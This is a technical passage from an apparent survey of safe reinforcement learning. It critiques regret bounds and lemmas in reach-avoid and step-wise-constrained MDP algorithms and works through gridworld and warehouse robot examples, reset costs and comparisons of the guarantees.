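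The error can exceed the last change in the estimate. If an action opens a door with probability 0.1 and otherwise does nothing, each round removes a tenth of the remaining error, so when the last change is 0.0001, the estimate is still about 0.001 too low. In general, as long as the true probabilities are plausible, the estimate is too low by at most ε · T*, where ε is the threshold for stopping and T* is the average number of steps the best policy takes per attempt to reach the goal or a flagged state. This is because one more round would raise the estimate by at most ε, and that round is at least as favourable as one step of the best policy under the true probabilities. Each step of the best policy therefore adds at most ε to the shortfall.

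In episode k, the algorithm uses a threshold of at most 1/(2t_k), where t_k is the time step when the episode begins. The total error then grows only logarithmically with the number of steps, and the fourth line of the theorem needs an extra term of about T* times this error.

### The assertion about the hitting time

The bound so far is for a given α_K. It grows as √K only if the longest deadline grows slowly. To show this slow growth, Majumdar and colleagues rely on the claim in Lemma B.1 that the policy reaches the goal in the optimistic model at least as soon, on average, as the best policy does in the real MDP.

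The model's optimism does not ensure that a policy finishes quickly. A policy with a high success probability may still be slow, and p_min limits only the real transition probabilities, not the model's. UC-SSP avoids this problem because every step has a minimum cost, so a policy with a low total cost must also finish quickly.

The asserted logarithmic limit on α_K is false for the algorithm as published. The robot that waited at Start for an improbable jump to Dock is a counterexample. It satisfies all the conditions of the theorem, but its deadlines grow roughly in proportion to K, and it adds 0.875 to the regret in every episode. The inequality for R(K) in terms of α_K, with the corrections above, still holds in this example. But if α_K grows like K, then √(Kα_K) does too, and the inequality no longer guarantees that the learner improves. The proof therefore shows that the regret is sublinear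 if the longest deadline grows more slowly than K, ignoring logarithmic factors.

An earlier version of the paper included a check that would not have prevented this. The algorithm continued value iteration until the expected time to the goal in the model was at most Λ, which the paper asserted would always happen. By that version's formula, Λ is about 92,000 steps in the warehouse. After a million waits, the robot's expected wait in the model is a little over 80 steps, so the policy would pass the check. If the expected wait exceeded Λ, more rounds of value iteration would not make the jump to Dock more likely, and the computation might never stop. Majumdar and colleagues published the paper at ICML 2025, and its entry in the proceedings lists no correction.

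The learner can close the gap using the graph, which it must already have because it needed the graph to compile the flagged list. It can exclude every transition that the graph does not contain. In the waiting example, this removes the jump to Dock immediately, whereas a learner using only data and p_min would need roughly 11,000 waits to rule it out. For the remaining transitions, the learner can reject any model that gives one of them a probability below p_min. The real MDP passes both tests, so the model stays optimistic.

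The repair also needs a rule for ties. In the earlier example, the robot can drive back and forth between two aisles, and a turn-off in aisle B succeeds with probability 0.9. After two rounds of value iteration with accurate probabilities, both aisles have a value of 0.9, so in aisle B, driving to aisle A is worth as much as taking the turn-off. A learner that breaks the tie in favour of driving has a policy that never reaches the goal, even though every estimate is correct. The row sums for the aisles then stay at 1, and the deadline rule gives no deadline.

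It is enough for value iteration to replace a state's chosen action only when another action gives a strictly higher value. In aisle B, turning off reaches a value of 0.9 in the first round, and driving later equals that value but doesn't exceed it, so the robot turns off.

This rule works in general. Suppose the resulting policy could stay forever in a set of unflagged states without reaching the goal. Among the states in the set with the highest value, take one that reached this value first. Its value is an average over next states in the set, none of which has a higher value, so all of them must have reached the same value in an earlier round, which contradicts the choice of state. The policy therefore has a path to the goal from every unflagged state, and each step along it has probability at least p_min in the model. The earlier reasoning about paths and moments then gives a deadline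 that grows logarithmically with K, and the √K rate follows.

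## The size of the guarantee and the test on a gridworld

A regret bound that grows like √K can still be too large to be useful. Majumdar and colleagues tested their algorithm on a small gridworld, so we can put the gridworld's numbers into the theorem and compare the resulting bound with how the learner performed.

The gridworld is six cells by six. The outer ring is wall, which leaves 16 cells for the robot. The robot has to reach a goal cell without hitting a wall, and it can move right, left, up or down, so A = 4. A move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise leaves the robot where it is. The walls count as one absorbing unsafe state, so S = 17. The lowest non-zero transition probability is 0.1, and δ is also 0.1.

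### The limit on the deadline

The theorem's limit on the longest deadline depends on Λ = S · log(δ/6) / log(1 − p_min^S). Here p_min^S is 0.1¹⁷, or 10⁻¹⁷. For such a small x, log(1 − x) is almost exactly −x, so

Λ ≈ 17 · 4.09 / 10⁻¹⁷ ≈ 7 × 10¹⁸ steps.

For the first 10,000 episodes, the limit of 3Λ · log(2√K) is about 1.1 × 10²⁰ steps. A simulator running a million steps per second would need 3.5 million years to run one episode that long.

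This gridworld needs deadlines far shorter than Λ. Suppose the start and the goal are in opposite corners, six moves apart, and the policy takes a shortest route from every cell. With the true probabilities, the deadline rule gives 10 steps in episode 10,000 and 14 steps in episode one billion. Λ is much larger because it allows for a route through all 17 states on which each step succeeds one time in ten.

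If this limit replaces the longest deadline α_K, the regret bound falls below the trivial bound of K only after about 5 × 10²⁸ episodes.

### The bound with a deadline of 50 steps

Now suppose the longest deadline were only 50 steps. The leading term of the bound, 8S · √(8AKα_K · log(2AKα_K/δ)), is below K when

K > (8S)² · 8A · α_K · log(2AKα_K/δ).

The first two factors are 136² · 32 = 591,872. Multiplying by 50 gives about 29.6 million. The logarithm is about 28.9 when K is near a billion, so the right-hand side is about 855 million. The smaller terms raise the crossing point to about 873 million episodes:

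| Term of the bound | Value at K = 873 million |
| --- | --- |
| 8S · √(8AKα_K · log(2AKα_K/δ)) | 863.8 million |
| 4 · √(2Kα_K · log(6(Kα_K)²/δ)) | 8.6 million |
| √(2Kα_K · log(6/δ)) | 0.6 million |
| α_K · (1 + log(Kα_K))/2 | about 640 |
| 2√K | about 59,000 |

Correcting the proof to account for counts that stay fixed during each episode roughly doubles this number, to 1.8 billion. After 10,000 episodes, the leading term alone is 2.3 million, 230 times the trivial bound.

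Majumdar and colleagues suggest using the bound to check when the average regret R(K)/K is small enough to stop. The bound guarantees an average of at most 0.1 only after about 10¹¹ episodes. A robot that makes one move per second and needs seven moves per episode would take over 20,000 years to complete them.

The bound also depends very little on what happens during learning. Apart from the longest deadline, it contains only numbers that the designer knew beforehand, so a learner that found the best policy in its fifth episode would have to continue about as long as one that found it after a million. A low average doesn't ensure that the latest policy is good, so the guarantee applies to a policy drawn at random from all the episodes so far.

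A check on the current policy would need far fewer episodes, though it is not in the paper. The learner could also compute the policy's success probability in the least favourable plausible model. As long as the true probabilities are plausible, v* − v_k is at most the optimistic estimate minus this probability. For a six-move route in the gridworld, the least favourable model adds a small risk of hitting a wall to every move. With the published confidence margin, the difference between the two estimates falls to 0.1 after about 2.7 million tries of each move, or 2.4 million episodes on that route. That is still a lot for 16 cells, but about 40,000 times fewer than the regret bound requires.

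### What the learner did

Majumdar and colleagues ran the algorithm ten times on this gridworld. Average regret dropped very quickly, and they conclude that the learner found an optimal policy within the first few episodes. The deadlines started very short and lengthened as the estimates improved.

So the bound is far too pessimistic here, but the gridworld is also an unusually easy test. A failed move only delays the robot, so a given policy always leads it along the same cells. That path reaches the goal, runs into a wall or loops, so every policy succeeds with probability 1 or 0. The average regret is therefore the fraction of episodes in which the learner used a policy that could never succeed. No route carries an unavoidable risk, so the learner never has to weigh one risky route against another, as it must with the ledge and the corridor.

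The experiment also assumes a known graph, and in this gridworld the graph alone is enough to solve the task. A planner can choose moves that either take the robot to the next cell on a route or leave it in place. Repeating these moves brings the robot to the goal with probability 1, whether each move succeeds 90% or 10% of the time. Such a planner would have zero regret from the first episode, but the published algorithm does not use the graph this way.

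The published confidence margin is so wide that a fast start is hard to explain. A move into the wall keeps an estimated success probability of 1 until the robot has tried it about 440 times, so a learner that began with that move would repeat it for about 400 episodes. If the implementation used this margin, its early success came from how it broke ties among actions with an estimate of 1, rather than from the data.

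Majumdar and colleagues tested only this kind of world. Their tests had no traps other than the walls and no tasks that repeat forever, although the reduction to reach-avoid tasks is meant to handle such repeating tasks.

### The comparison with ω-PAC

Majumdar and colleagues compare their learner with ω-PAC, the algorithm behind their graph-learning method, which Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi introduced in *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* (2023). ω-PAC also starts every run in the initial state, but it uses its data on an action only after m tries, where

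m = S²T² · log(2SA/δ) / (2ε²), rounded up.

T is the recurrence time. If the agent follows any fixed policy for T steps, then with probability at least 1 − ε it has entered a set of states it will never leave and visited each of them at least twice. With probability at least 1 − δ, the final policy is within 6ε of the best.

The measured comparison uses a 4×4 grid with only four open cells. The average regret of Majumdar and colleagues' learner fell much faster than ω-PAC's. They believe this is because their learner uses its data from the start, while ω-PAC waits. The formula supports this explanation, since with S = T = 5 and ε = δ = 0.1, ω-PAC does not use an action's results until it has tried that action about 187,000 times.

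A smaller m might narrow the gap. Perez and colleagues ran ω-PAC on a gridworld with a trap and two cells that the robot had to visit repeatedly. The combined MDP had 12 states, the formula gives an m of about 71 million, and learning took about 40 minutes. Every run they observed produced an optimal policy, so they suspect that m is larger than necessary. On a chain of eight states, a small m was usually enough.

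The published curves for grids with side lengths from 4 to 16 show the number of episodes each guarantee requires in theory, not the number either algorithm used. For their own algorithm, Majumdar and colleagues count the episodes until the bound on average regret reaches 0.1. For ω-PAC, they count the episodes until the guarantee ensures that at most a tenth of the episodes so far used a policy that is not near-optimal. With p_min set to 0.01 and T set to the number of states, they find that their bound is tighter, especially on larger grids.

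This ranking depends on the longest deadline. The table applies both theorems with ε = δ = 0.1, first with a longest deadline equal to the number of states and then with the limit based on Λ:

| Side length | States | ω-PAC | Regret bound, short deadline | Regret bound, limit from Λ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 5 | 2 × 10⁹ | 7 × 10⁸ | 7 × 10²¹ |
| 6 | 17 | 10¹² | 3 × 10¹⁰ | 10⁴⁸ |
| 16 | 197 | 3 × 10¹⁷ | 7 × 10¹³ | 10⁴¹³ |

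Only the short deadline reproduces the reported pattern, so the curves probably do not use the paper's limit on deadlines. The ω-PAC column also relies on a lenient standard, because its theorem counts a policy as near-optimal if it is within 9ε (0.9 here) of the best. A recurrence time of 17 is also too short for the grid with side length 6, since a robot circling a ten-cell loop needs at least 20 steps to visit each cell twice.

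When T is unknown, Perez and colleagues derive a limit on it from p_min, and their formula also contains p_min^S. On the smallest grid, the formula gives a T of 3 × 10¹¹ steps. This raises ω-PAC's requirement to about 7 × 10³⁰ episodes, because the number of episodes grows with T² (T³ divided by the run length T). With the same information, the regret bound requires 7 × 10²¹ episodes. The regret bound therefore requires fewer episodes whether both algorithms are given a realistic time limit or only p_min, though in the second case neither number is of practical use.

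### Limits based on the time to settle

The factor p_min^S stands in for how long the process takes to settle, which the designer may know more directly. Wagner and colleagues use a bound B on the transient time, which is the longest average settling time over all deterministic policies and starting states.

In the gridworld with side length 6, a policy can pass through at most 15 cells before it reaches the goal, a wall or a cell it has already visited. Each move takes 1/0.9 steps on average, so the transient time is at most about 17 steps. The corresponding Λ was 7 × 10¹⁸.

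Leaving out constants and logarithms, Wagner and colleagues require B/ε² samples of each action in each state for reachability tasks. With B = 17 and ε = 0.1, that is 1,700 samples per state-action pair, or about 116,000 for all 68 pairs. They report that the earlier method of Voloshin and colleagues needs about S²B/ε⁴ samples per pair, plus 1/p_min, which is about 49 million per pair. The formula for ω-PAC, S³AT³/ε⁴, gives about 10¹² steps in total when T is 17.

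Part of this saving comes from the assumption that the learner can sample any state without travelling there. ω-PAC and Majumdar and colleagues' learner have to travel, so they need about a million runs for each sample of a state that they reach once in a million runs. Wagner and colleagues' guarantee also covers only the final policy, so it does not limit regret during learning.

A known B could replace Λ in the deadline limit without such samples, by an argument that appears in neither paper. Suppose a policy succeeds from the initial state with probability v and never loops forever. Each attempt takes at most B steps on average, a reset takes one more, and the policy needs 1/v attempts on average. Its expected time to the goal is then at most (B + 1)/v from the initial state, and at most B + 1 steps longer from any other state. In the gridworld, where the best policy has v = 1, the total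 is at most 36 steps. The regret bound would fall below K after about 3 × 10¹⁰ episodes instead of 5 × 10²⁸. For the proof to hold, the learner would also have to reject optimistic models that take more than B steps on average to settle.

The algorithm needs a value for B. If nobody can supply one, Wagner and colleagues run the algorithm repeatedly on more and more data, setting B to N^(1/4) and ε to N^(−1/4), where N is the number of samples per action. With 10,000 samples per action, B is 10 and ε is 0.1. In the gridworld, the guess for B becomes valid after about 80,000 samples per action. The policies converge to the best one with probability 1, but a designer who does not know the transient time cannot tell when the guess has become valid, and so does not know when to stop.

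## How much time in unsafe states remains possible

The regret R(K) measures lost success probability. It doesn't tell us how often the robot falls into the pit, or how long it stays stuck somewhere. Under the two mechanisms, a flagged state holds the robot for one step per entry, while a trap that nobody flagged holds it until the deadline. Over K episodes, the total is

N(K) + L(K),

where N(K) is the number of entries into flagged states and L(K) is the number of steps lost in unflagged traps.

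The second part can be much larger. A robot following the corridor policy ends a quarter of its attempts in Closet. If Closet is on the list, the robot spends about 333 steps there in 1,000 episodes, one step per visit. If Closet is not on the list and the deadline is 43 steps, the robot gets stuck in about 250 episodes and waits about 40 steps each time, or about 10,000 steps in all. The real total would be higher, because the deadline lengthens as the robot collects data in Closet.

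Which part matters more depends on the harm. A fall damages a robot when it lands, so a quick reset does little to reduce the damage, and N(K) matters most. An overheated room does more damage with each time step, so a single missed trap can do more harm than hundreds of flagged entries.

By themselves, episode deadlines and reset actions guarantee little. A failed attempt takes at least two steps, one to enter the flagged state and one to reset, so an episode with a deadline of 44 steps can contain up to 22 failed attempts.

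### Zero regret and 250 falls

Suppose the best policy succeeds with probability 0.8 per attempt, as in the earlier example with 5-step attempts, and every failure ends in the pit. If the deadline rarely interrupts an episode, the robot falls 0.25 times per episode on average. A learner that followed this policy from the first episode would have zero regret but still fall about 250 times in 1,000 episodes. The standard deviation is about 18 falls, so chance changes the total very little.

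Low regret does limit how many more falls the learner has than the best policy. Majumdar and colleagues do not derive such a limit, but it follows from their definitions. A policy with success probability v_k enters flagged states at most (1 − v_k)/v_k times per episode on average. If v_k is more than half of v*, this exceeds the best policy's number by at most 2(v* − v_k)/v*². If v_k is lower, the episode adds at least v*/2 to the regret, so there can be at most 2R(K)/v* such episodes, each with at most α_K/2 entries, where α_K is the longest deadline. The expected number of entries is therefore at most the average of

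K · (1 − v*)/v* + R(K) · (α_K/v* + 2/v*²).

The first term grows linearly unless v* = 1. In the gridworld of the previous section, v* is 1, so low regret there means few collisions. With a regret of 100 and a longest deadline of 44 steps, the limit is 4,600 however many episodes the robot runs. In the warehouse, the first term alone allows one fall per seven episodes indefinitely.

Regret also doesn't depend on how the robot fails. Suppose two routes both succeed with probability 0.8, but the robot ends up in Pit when it fails on the first and in Closet when it fails on the second. Both routes have zero regret, although the robot falls 250 times on the first and never on the second. A robot that waits at Start forever has the highest possible regret but never falls.

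### Learning which states are unsafe

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints* (Xiong, Du and Huang, 2023) bounds the time in unsafe states directly. Each state has a cost between 0 and 1 and is unsafe if that cost exceeds a known threshold τ. The learner doesn't know the costs, but gets a noisy reading of a state's cost each time it arrives there. The violation is the sum, over all steps, of the amount by which the cost exceeds τ. If τ is 0.6, each step in a state with cost 0.9 adds 0.3. A step in a safe state adds 0, so it cannot make up for an unsafe one, unlike in earlier work that limits only the expected total cost of an episode.

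The SUCBVI algorithm builds its own list of flagged states, treating every state and action as safe at first. It marks a state as unsafe once the average reading there exceeds τ by more than a confidence margin. It then works backwards from the last step of the episode and marks every state where each action has led to a marked state at least once. In all other states, it chooses only among actions that have never led to a marked state.

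Episodes have a fixed length of H steps, and entering an unsafe state does not trigger a reset, so a robot in a pit adds to the violation until the episode ends. With T = KH steps in total, Xiong and colleagues prove that the violation is at most of the order

√(ST) + S²AH²,

ignoring logarithms. If every unsafe state exceeds the threshold by at least g, the first term becomes S/g, and the bound stops growing with T.

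The first term comes from learning the costs. It takes about 1/g² visits to tell a state that exceeds the threshold by g from a safe one, and each visit adds g to the total excess, so each such state contributes about 1/g. If g can be arbitrarily small, the worst case is S states that exceed the threshold by so little that the learner never becomes sure they are unsafe. With T/S visits to each, that excess is about √(S/T) per visit, which adds up to about √(ST) over T steps.

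The second term comes from transitions the learner has not seen before. The learner avoids every danger it can foresee from past transitions, so it can enter a marked state only after a new one. Each combination of state, action, next state and time step is new only once, so there can be at most S²AH new transitions, and each can lead to violations in up to H steps. For a gridworld with 17 states, four actions and 50-step episodes, this term is 2.9 million. Even with a violation of 1 at every step, the learner would need about 58,000 episodes to reach that total.

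Resets would help here, though the argument for this is in neither paper. Suppose the designer lists the unsafe states, the robot resets on entering one, and the learner updates its marks after every entry. The learner then doesn't need to learn the costs, and each surprise leads to at most one entry. If the transition probabilities are the same at every time step, there are at most S²A surprises. In the gridworld, the robot would hit a wall at most 1,156 times, however long it ran.

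Xiong and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound. Any learner whose expected regret is at most HK/24 in every MDP has an expected violation of at least order √(ST) in some MDP. Regret here is the reward lost compared with the best policy that never enters an unsafe state. The condition on regret excludes learners that avoid violations by doing nothing useful. The lower bound is consistent with the bound that involves g because it allows unsafe states that exceed the threshold by less and less as T grows.

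This all assumes that some policy, followed from the start, has no chance of entering an unsafe state. The learner does not have to know this policy, or any safe action. In the warehouse, the corridor policy is one because it never leads to Pit. Once SUCBVI had seen a fall from the ledge, it would settle on the corridor, whereas the learner of Majumdar and colleagues is meant to settle on the ledge, which succeeds more often. Each learner would then have zero regret by its own measure.

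However, if the corridor led to the pit even once in a million tries, no policy would satisfy the assumption. After recording both kinds of fall at the same time step, SUCBVI would mark Start. In a marked state it maximises reward regardless of the costs, so it would return to the ledge, where one try in ten ends in a fall.

### Rare dangers and small excesses

Zuo, Stradi and colleagues (2026), in *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints*, let the cost depend on the action and the time step as well as the state. (A CMDP, or constrained MDP, is an MDP with limits on costs.) Like SUCBVI, their algorithm SVAE requires only that a safe policy exist from the start. Its violation is at most of the order of H√(SAK) + S²AH², or SAH/g + S²AH² if every unsafe action's cost exceeds the threshold by at least g. The leading terms are larger than for SUCBVI because the learner has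 more costs to estimate. If the costs depend only on the state, the learner can pool its cost observations and match SUCBVI's rates.

The main advance is in the regret, which is at most of the order

√(SAH · min{V, K · Var*}) + S√(AH³ · min{K, C}) + S²AH².

Var* is the largest variance of the total reward under any safe policy. V is the total variance along the learner's own path, counted in each episode up to the first unsafe action. C measures how hard it is to recognise the unsafe actions within reach of a safe policy. An action that exceeds the threshold by g contributes 1/g². An action that is harmless in itself but leads to a dead end with probability p contributes 1/p times the difficulty of recognising the dead end. When every safe policy has a predictable reward, Var* is 0 and the regret grows only logarithmically once K is well above C. Zuo and colleagues also prove a lower bound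 that contains both Var* and C, so a learner cannot avoid either difficulty.

They tested the role of C in a small MDP with two actions at the start. The safe one gives a reward of 0.4. The other gives 0.5 but leads with probability p to a state where both actions exceed the threshold by g. The results are averages over 20 runs of 10,000 episodes:

| p | g | Times the learner took the unsafe action | Visits to the dead end | Total violation |
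| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.40 | 0.20 | 117 | 46.5 | 9.3 |
| 0.05 | 0.20 | 932 | 46.5 | 9.3 |
| 0.20 | 0.30 | 127 | 26.0 | 7.8 |
| 0.20 | 0.10 | 1,057 | 214.1 | 21.4 |

A rarer dead end takes longer to rule out but does not add to the violation, because the learner needs the same number of visits to recognise it. A smaller excess requires more visits, and the total violation rises even though each visit is less harmful. The learner never took the action again after ruling it out. However, the experiment used only 0.17 times the theoretical confidence margin for costs. With the full margin, the learner would need roughly 35 times as many visits.

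A second test shows why the marks have to spread backwards. One branch gave the higher reward but led three moves later to a state with no safe action. Once SVAE had recognised that state, it never entered the branch again. A version that judged each action only by its own cost entered the branch another 9,910 times on average, and its total violation was 1,994, compared with 12 for SVAE.

Zuo and colleagues also compared SVAE with SUCBVI on a 5×5 gridworld in which some direct moves towards the goal were unsafe. Over 10,000 episodes of 20 steps, the total violation averaged 1,426 for SVAE, 1,546 for SUCBVI and 2,816 for a learner that ignored costs. Each unsafe move exceeded the threshold by only 0.1 to 0.25, so SVAE's total corresponds to between 5,700 and 14,300 unsafe moves. In the last 500 episodes, it still made an unsafe move every two to five episodes, about as often as the zero-regret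 learner falls into the pit. SVAE's regret was negative, at −2,406, because unsafe moves earned it more reward than the best safe policy could.

### Keeping the probability of failure below p

A bound on the total violation can still allow much of it to occur in the first episodes, when the learner has the least data. In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Reach-Avoid Problems with Entropy Regularization*, Mazumdar, Wisniewski and Bujorianu (2026; a different group from Majumdar and colleagues) aim for a guarantee that holds from the first episode. They call a policy p-safe if the probability of entering an unsafe state before reaching the goal is at most p. Their learner minimises the expected cost of reaching the goal, and with probability at least 1 − 2δ it is supposed to use only p-safe policies.

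The designer has to supply a safe action in every state from which the robot could enter an unsafe one. An action is safe if it leads to an unsafe state with probability at most p/T_max, where T_max is a known limit on the length of an episode. Over T_max steps, these risks add up to at most p. With p = 0.2 and T_max = 50, the permitted risk is 0.004 per step. The learner uses a baseline policy built from these actions until it has enough data to find a better one. When it searches for a better policy, it adds three confidence margins to each estimated risk, so it underestimates a risk only if the data are unusually misleading.

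The method also requires every policy to reach the goal within T_max steps, which excludes traps and endless loops. Mazumdar and colleagues infer this limit from the weaker assumption that every policy reaches the goal eventually, but the inference fails for a robot whose wheels can slip. Such a robot eventually reaches the goal, but no fixed number of steps is certain to be enough.

The first of the two algorithms has a regret in cost of at most the order of S√(A · T_max³ · K)/(p − p_s), where p_s is the failure probability of the baseline policy. This bound is useless if the baseline is barely safe enough, because p − p_s is then close to zero. The second algorithm rewards policies that spread their choices over more actions, and its stated bound does not include the factor 1/(p − p_s).

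A fixed p does not make failures rare in the long run. With p = 0.2, up to 200 of 1,000 episodes may include an unsafe state on average, which is close to the 250 falls above. A learner that minimises cost will often reach this limit. In Mazumdar and colleagues' test, with p = 0.5, the best permitted policy entered the unsafe state in about half of all episodes. To limit the expected number of failed episodes to ten in 1,000, the designer would have to set p to 0.01 and find safe actions that are correspondingly safer.

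The published policy can also break the limit if the robot can leave unsafe states, as this example (not from the paper) shows. On its way to a junction, a robot touches the pedestrian walkway with probability 0.05. At the junction it can go round the walkway or cut across it, which would be the better route without the limit. The limit p is 0.2 and covers only the first contact. The best plan is therefore to always cut across if the robot has already touched the walkway, and otherwise to do so just often enough to add 0.15 to the probability of a first contact. Under this plan, the robot cuts across in 20% of episodes. But the published formula merges the two cases and makes the robot cut across with probability 0.2 whether or not it has already touched the walkway. The probability of touching the walkway is then 0.05 + 0.95 · 0.2 = 0.24. The problem didn't show up in the test because the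 unsafe state there was final.

The robot can keep to the limit by remembering whether it has already been in an unsafe state. Omidi, Begum and colleagues (2026), in *Computing Optimal Non-stationary Policies for the Probabilistic Reach—Avoid Problems*, point out that a planner needs this extra variable whenever the robot may continue after a violation. They study planning with known probabilities and show that a limit on failure can require even more memory. Suppose an action reaches the goal with probability 0.09, ends in the pit with probability 0.01 and otherwise changes nothing, and the robot may also wait. Any fixed rule that sometimes tries the action eventually fails with probability 0.1, so if the limit on failure is 0.09, the only permitted fixed rule is to wait forever. But a robot can instead choose at random, once at the start, whether to keep trying (with probability 0.9) or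 wait forever (with probability 0.1). It then fails with probability 0.09 and succeeds with probability 0.81. The assumptions of Mazumdar and colleagues exclude this case because they rule out endless waiting.

The table compares the four guarantees, leaving out logarithms:

| Work | What the bound limits | Rate | What the designer must know or assume | Resets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Majumdar and colleagues | Lost success probability | √K, if deadlines grow slowly | Every trap and p_min; no safe action | On entering a flagged state and after each episode |
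| Xiong and colleagues | Total excess cost of states | √(ST) + S²AH², or S/g + S²AH² | The threshold; a safe policy exists but may be unknown | Every H steps |
| Zuo and colleagues | Total excess cost of actions | H√(SAK) + S²AH², or SAH/g + S²AH² | The threshold; a safe policy exists but may be unknown | Every H steps |
| Mazumdar and colleagues | Probability of entering an unsafe state before the goal | At most p in each episode | T_max and a safe action in every state next to danger; no traps | After reaching the goal |

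Only the guarantee that holds from the first episode requires known safe actions. As in Heaven or Hell, a learner without such knowledge cannot tell a safe first step from a dangerous one. All four guarantees assume that the robot can start the next episode from its initial state, so none covers a fall that destroys the robot.

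## When resets are costly or unavailable

Majumdar and colleagues do not count resets in the regret, although a crew may need an hour to get a robot out of a pit. The simplest correction is to add a penalty to the regret for each reset.

### A fixed price for each reset

Tarbouriech and colleagues do this in their variant of UC-SSP for environments with traps. The learner minimises its total cost, and a reset costs J. Ordinary UC-SSP breaks down in such environments because a trap has an infinite expected cost, so the value iteration never settles. The variant therefore caps the value V(s) of every state at J:

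V(s) = the smaller of J and min over a of [c(s, a) + Σ T(s′ | s, a) · V(s′)],

where c(s, a) is the cost of taking action a in state s. The cap, or finite-penalty criterion, comes from Kolobov and colleagues (2012).

Suppose each step in the warehouse costs 1 and J is 10. Pit and Closet then have a value of 10. The ledge policy satisfies V = 1 + 0.2V + 0.1 · 10, so V = 2.5. The corridor policy satisfies V = 1 + 0.6V + 0.1 · 10, so V = 5. The learner chooses the ledge because its value is lower.

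The designer doesn't have to list the traps. An unlisted Closet misled the learner of Majumdar and colleagues because waiting there cost nothing and the model gave a small chance b per step of a jump to Dock. Here, each step of waiting costs 1, so waiting for the jump costs 1/b on average in the model. Once b falls below 0.1, this exceeds J, and the learner does better to reset. With the confidence margin from the earlier tables, b falls below 0.1 after a little over 10,000 tries in Closet.

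The deadline no longer depends on the policy either. In episode k it is

H_k = 6 · (J/c_min) · log(2√k),

where c_min is the lowest cost of any step. This is the earlier limit on UC-SSP's pivot horizon with J in place of c_max · D, which would be infinite here. For J = 10 and c_min = 1, the deadline in episode 10,000 is 318 steps. If the learner misses it, it resets and pays J.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the regret in cost after K episodes is at most of the order of

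J · S · √(A · Ω · K · log(ΩK/δ)), with Ω = 6 · (J/c_min) · log(2√K).

Up to logarithmic factors, this grows like J^(3/2) · √K. The designer has to know c_min and a J at least as large as the best expected cost from the initial state. That cost must also be finite without resets, so some policy has to reach the goal from the start with certainty. The warehouse has no such policy, so the guarantee does not formally cover it.

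In the main text, Tarbouriech and colleagues describe a reset that returns the learner to the initial state, but in the appendix the reset takes the learner straight to the goal. The proof uses the appendix version, in which a missed deadline adds J to the cost and ends the episode. For the warehouse to match this version, the crew would have to carry the robot to Dock. If they put it back at Start instead, a fall would add J plus the cost of another attempt. The value of Pit would then be 10 + V(Start), which is above the cap, and the ledge policy would cost about 2.9 instead of 2.5.

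Assigning a cost J to resets can also make it optimal to risk falling into a trap. Suppose a safe route takes four steps and always reaches the goal, while a shortcut takes one step but ends in a trap with probability 0.1. The safe route costs 4, so J = 5 meets the requirement. With J = 5, the shortcut costs only 1 + 0.1 · 5 = 1.5 on average, so a learner with perfect knowledge would take it and fall about 1,000 times in 10,000 episodes. Tarbouriech and colleagues state that the cap leaves the best value from the start unchanged, but here it lowers that value from 4 to 1.5. The safe route is better only when J exceeds 30, and raising J from 5 to 30 makes the regret bound about 15 times as large.

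The value of 1.5 also assumes that the learner resets as soon as it recognises the trap. The published description mentions the reset only at the end of an attempt. If the learner waited for the deadline, which is 159 steps in episode 10,000 for J = 5, each fall would cost 163 on top of the first step. The shortcut would then cost 17.3 on average, but the model's estimate would still be 1.5, and the regret would grow linearly. The learner should therefore treat the reset as an action it can take at any step, which the assumptions of the proof allow.

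### Steps that cost nothing

If some steps have zero cost, the artificial cost η that Tarbouriech and colleagues add to every step worsens the regret bound from √K to K^(2/3). The K^(2/3) rate comes from balancing two errors.

A small η permits long episodes. In the model, the expected time to the goal can be as large as a constant divided by η, so the deadline grows like 1/η and the estimation error over K episodes grows like √(K/η). A large η distorts the task, because it penalises routes with many cheap steps. For example, three steps that cost 1 each are cheaper than one step that costs 4, but if we add 1 to every step, the three-step route costs 6 and the single step 5. This bias adds up to about ηK. For a million episodes, leaving out constants, the two errors compare as follows:

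| Added cost η | Estimation error √(K/η) | Bias ηK |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 3,162 | 100,000 |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 0.001 | 31,623 | 1,000 |

They balance at η = K^(−1/3), where both equal K^(2/3). Tarbouriech and colleagues set η = k^(−1/3) in episode k, so the learner does not need to know K. The same rate applies if the environment has traps as well as free steps, with J^(3/2) as the factor in front.

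Later algorithms recovered the √K rate. Cohen and colleagues credit the first improvement to Rosenberg and colleagues (2020), and prove that their own fixed-horizon method has regret of order √((B*² + B*) · S · A · K), where B* bounds the best policy's expected cost from any state. This matches the lower bounds up to logarithmic factors. The method needs the time limit T* but no minimum cost. They report that a 2021 paper by Tarbouriech and colleagues reached a comparable bound without T*.

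A reset that leads straight to the goal would extend this method to environments with traps, because it guarantees a way to the goal from every state. Neither paper makes the following argument. We can add this reset as an ordinary action and divide all costs by J, so that the reset costs 1. The best expected cost from any state is then at most 1, and in the original units the leading term is at most about J · √(2SAK). The power of J drops from 3/2 to 1, and the warehouse is no longer an exception. The designer still has to choose J, and a low J still leads to falls.

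### Counting resets separately

An hour of a crew's time is hard to convert into steps of delay. *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes* (Dai, 2022) avoids this conversion by tracking reward and resets separately.

Dai studies a learner that earns rewards and runs without end. He measures a policy by its gain, which is its long-run average reward per step. An MDP is irrecoverable if the best gain is lower from some states than from others. Irrecoverability is narrower than irreversibility. For example, adding cream to coffee is irreversible, but it causes an irrecoverable loss only if the coffee was better without cream.

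A reset-equipped MDP has one additional action, which takes the learner from any state to the initial state with certainty and gives no reward. The learner decides when to use it. Dai treats each use as a reward of −1 on the second account, so the number of resets is a regret relative to a policy that never resets.

For this comparison to make sense, one policy has to be best on both accounts. Dai therefore assumes that the availability of resets does not raise the best gain from the initial state, and calls this the hazardous setting. Suppose a careful delivery route earns 0.5 per step forever. A risky route earns more per step, but one step in ten ends in the pit, and the robot then spends a step on a reset. If the risky route earns r per step, its gain with resets is r/1.1:

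| Reward per step on the risky route | Gain with resets | Does the assumption hold? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.54 | 0.491 | yes |
| 0.55 | 0.500 | yes |
| 0.60 | 0.545 | no |

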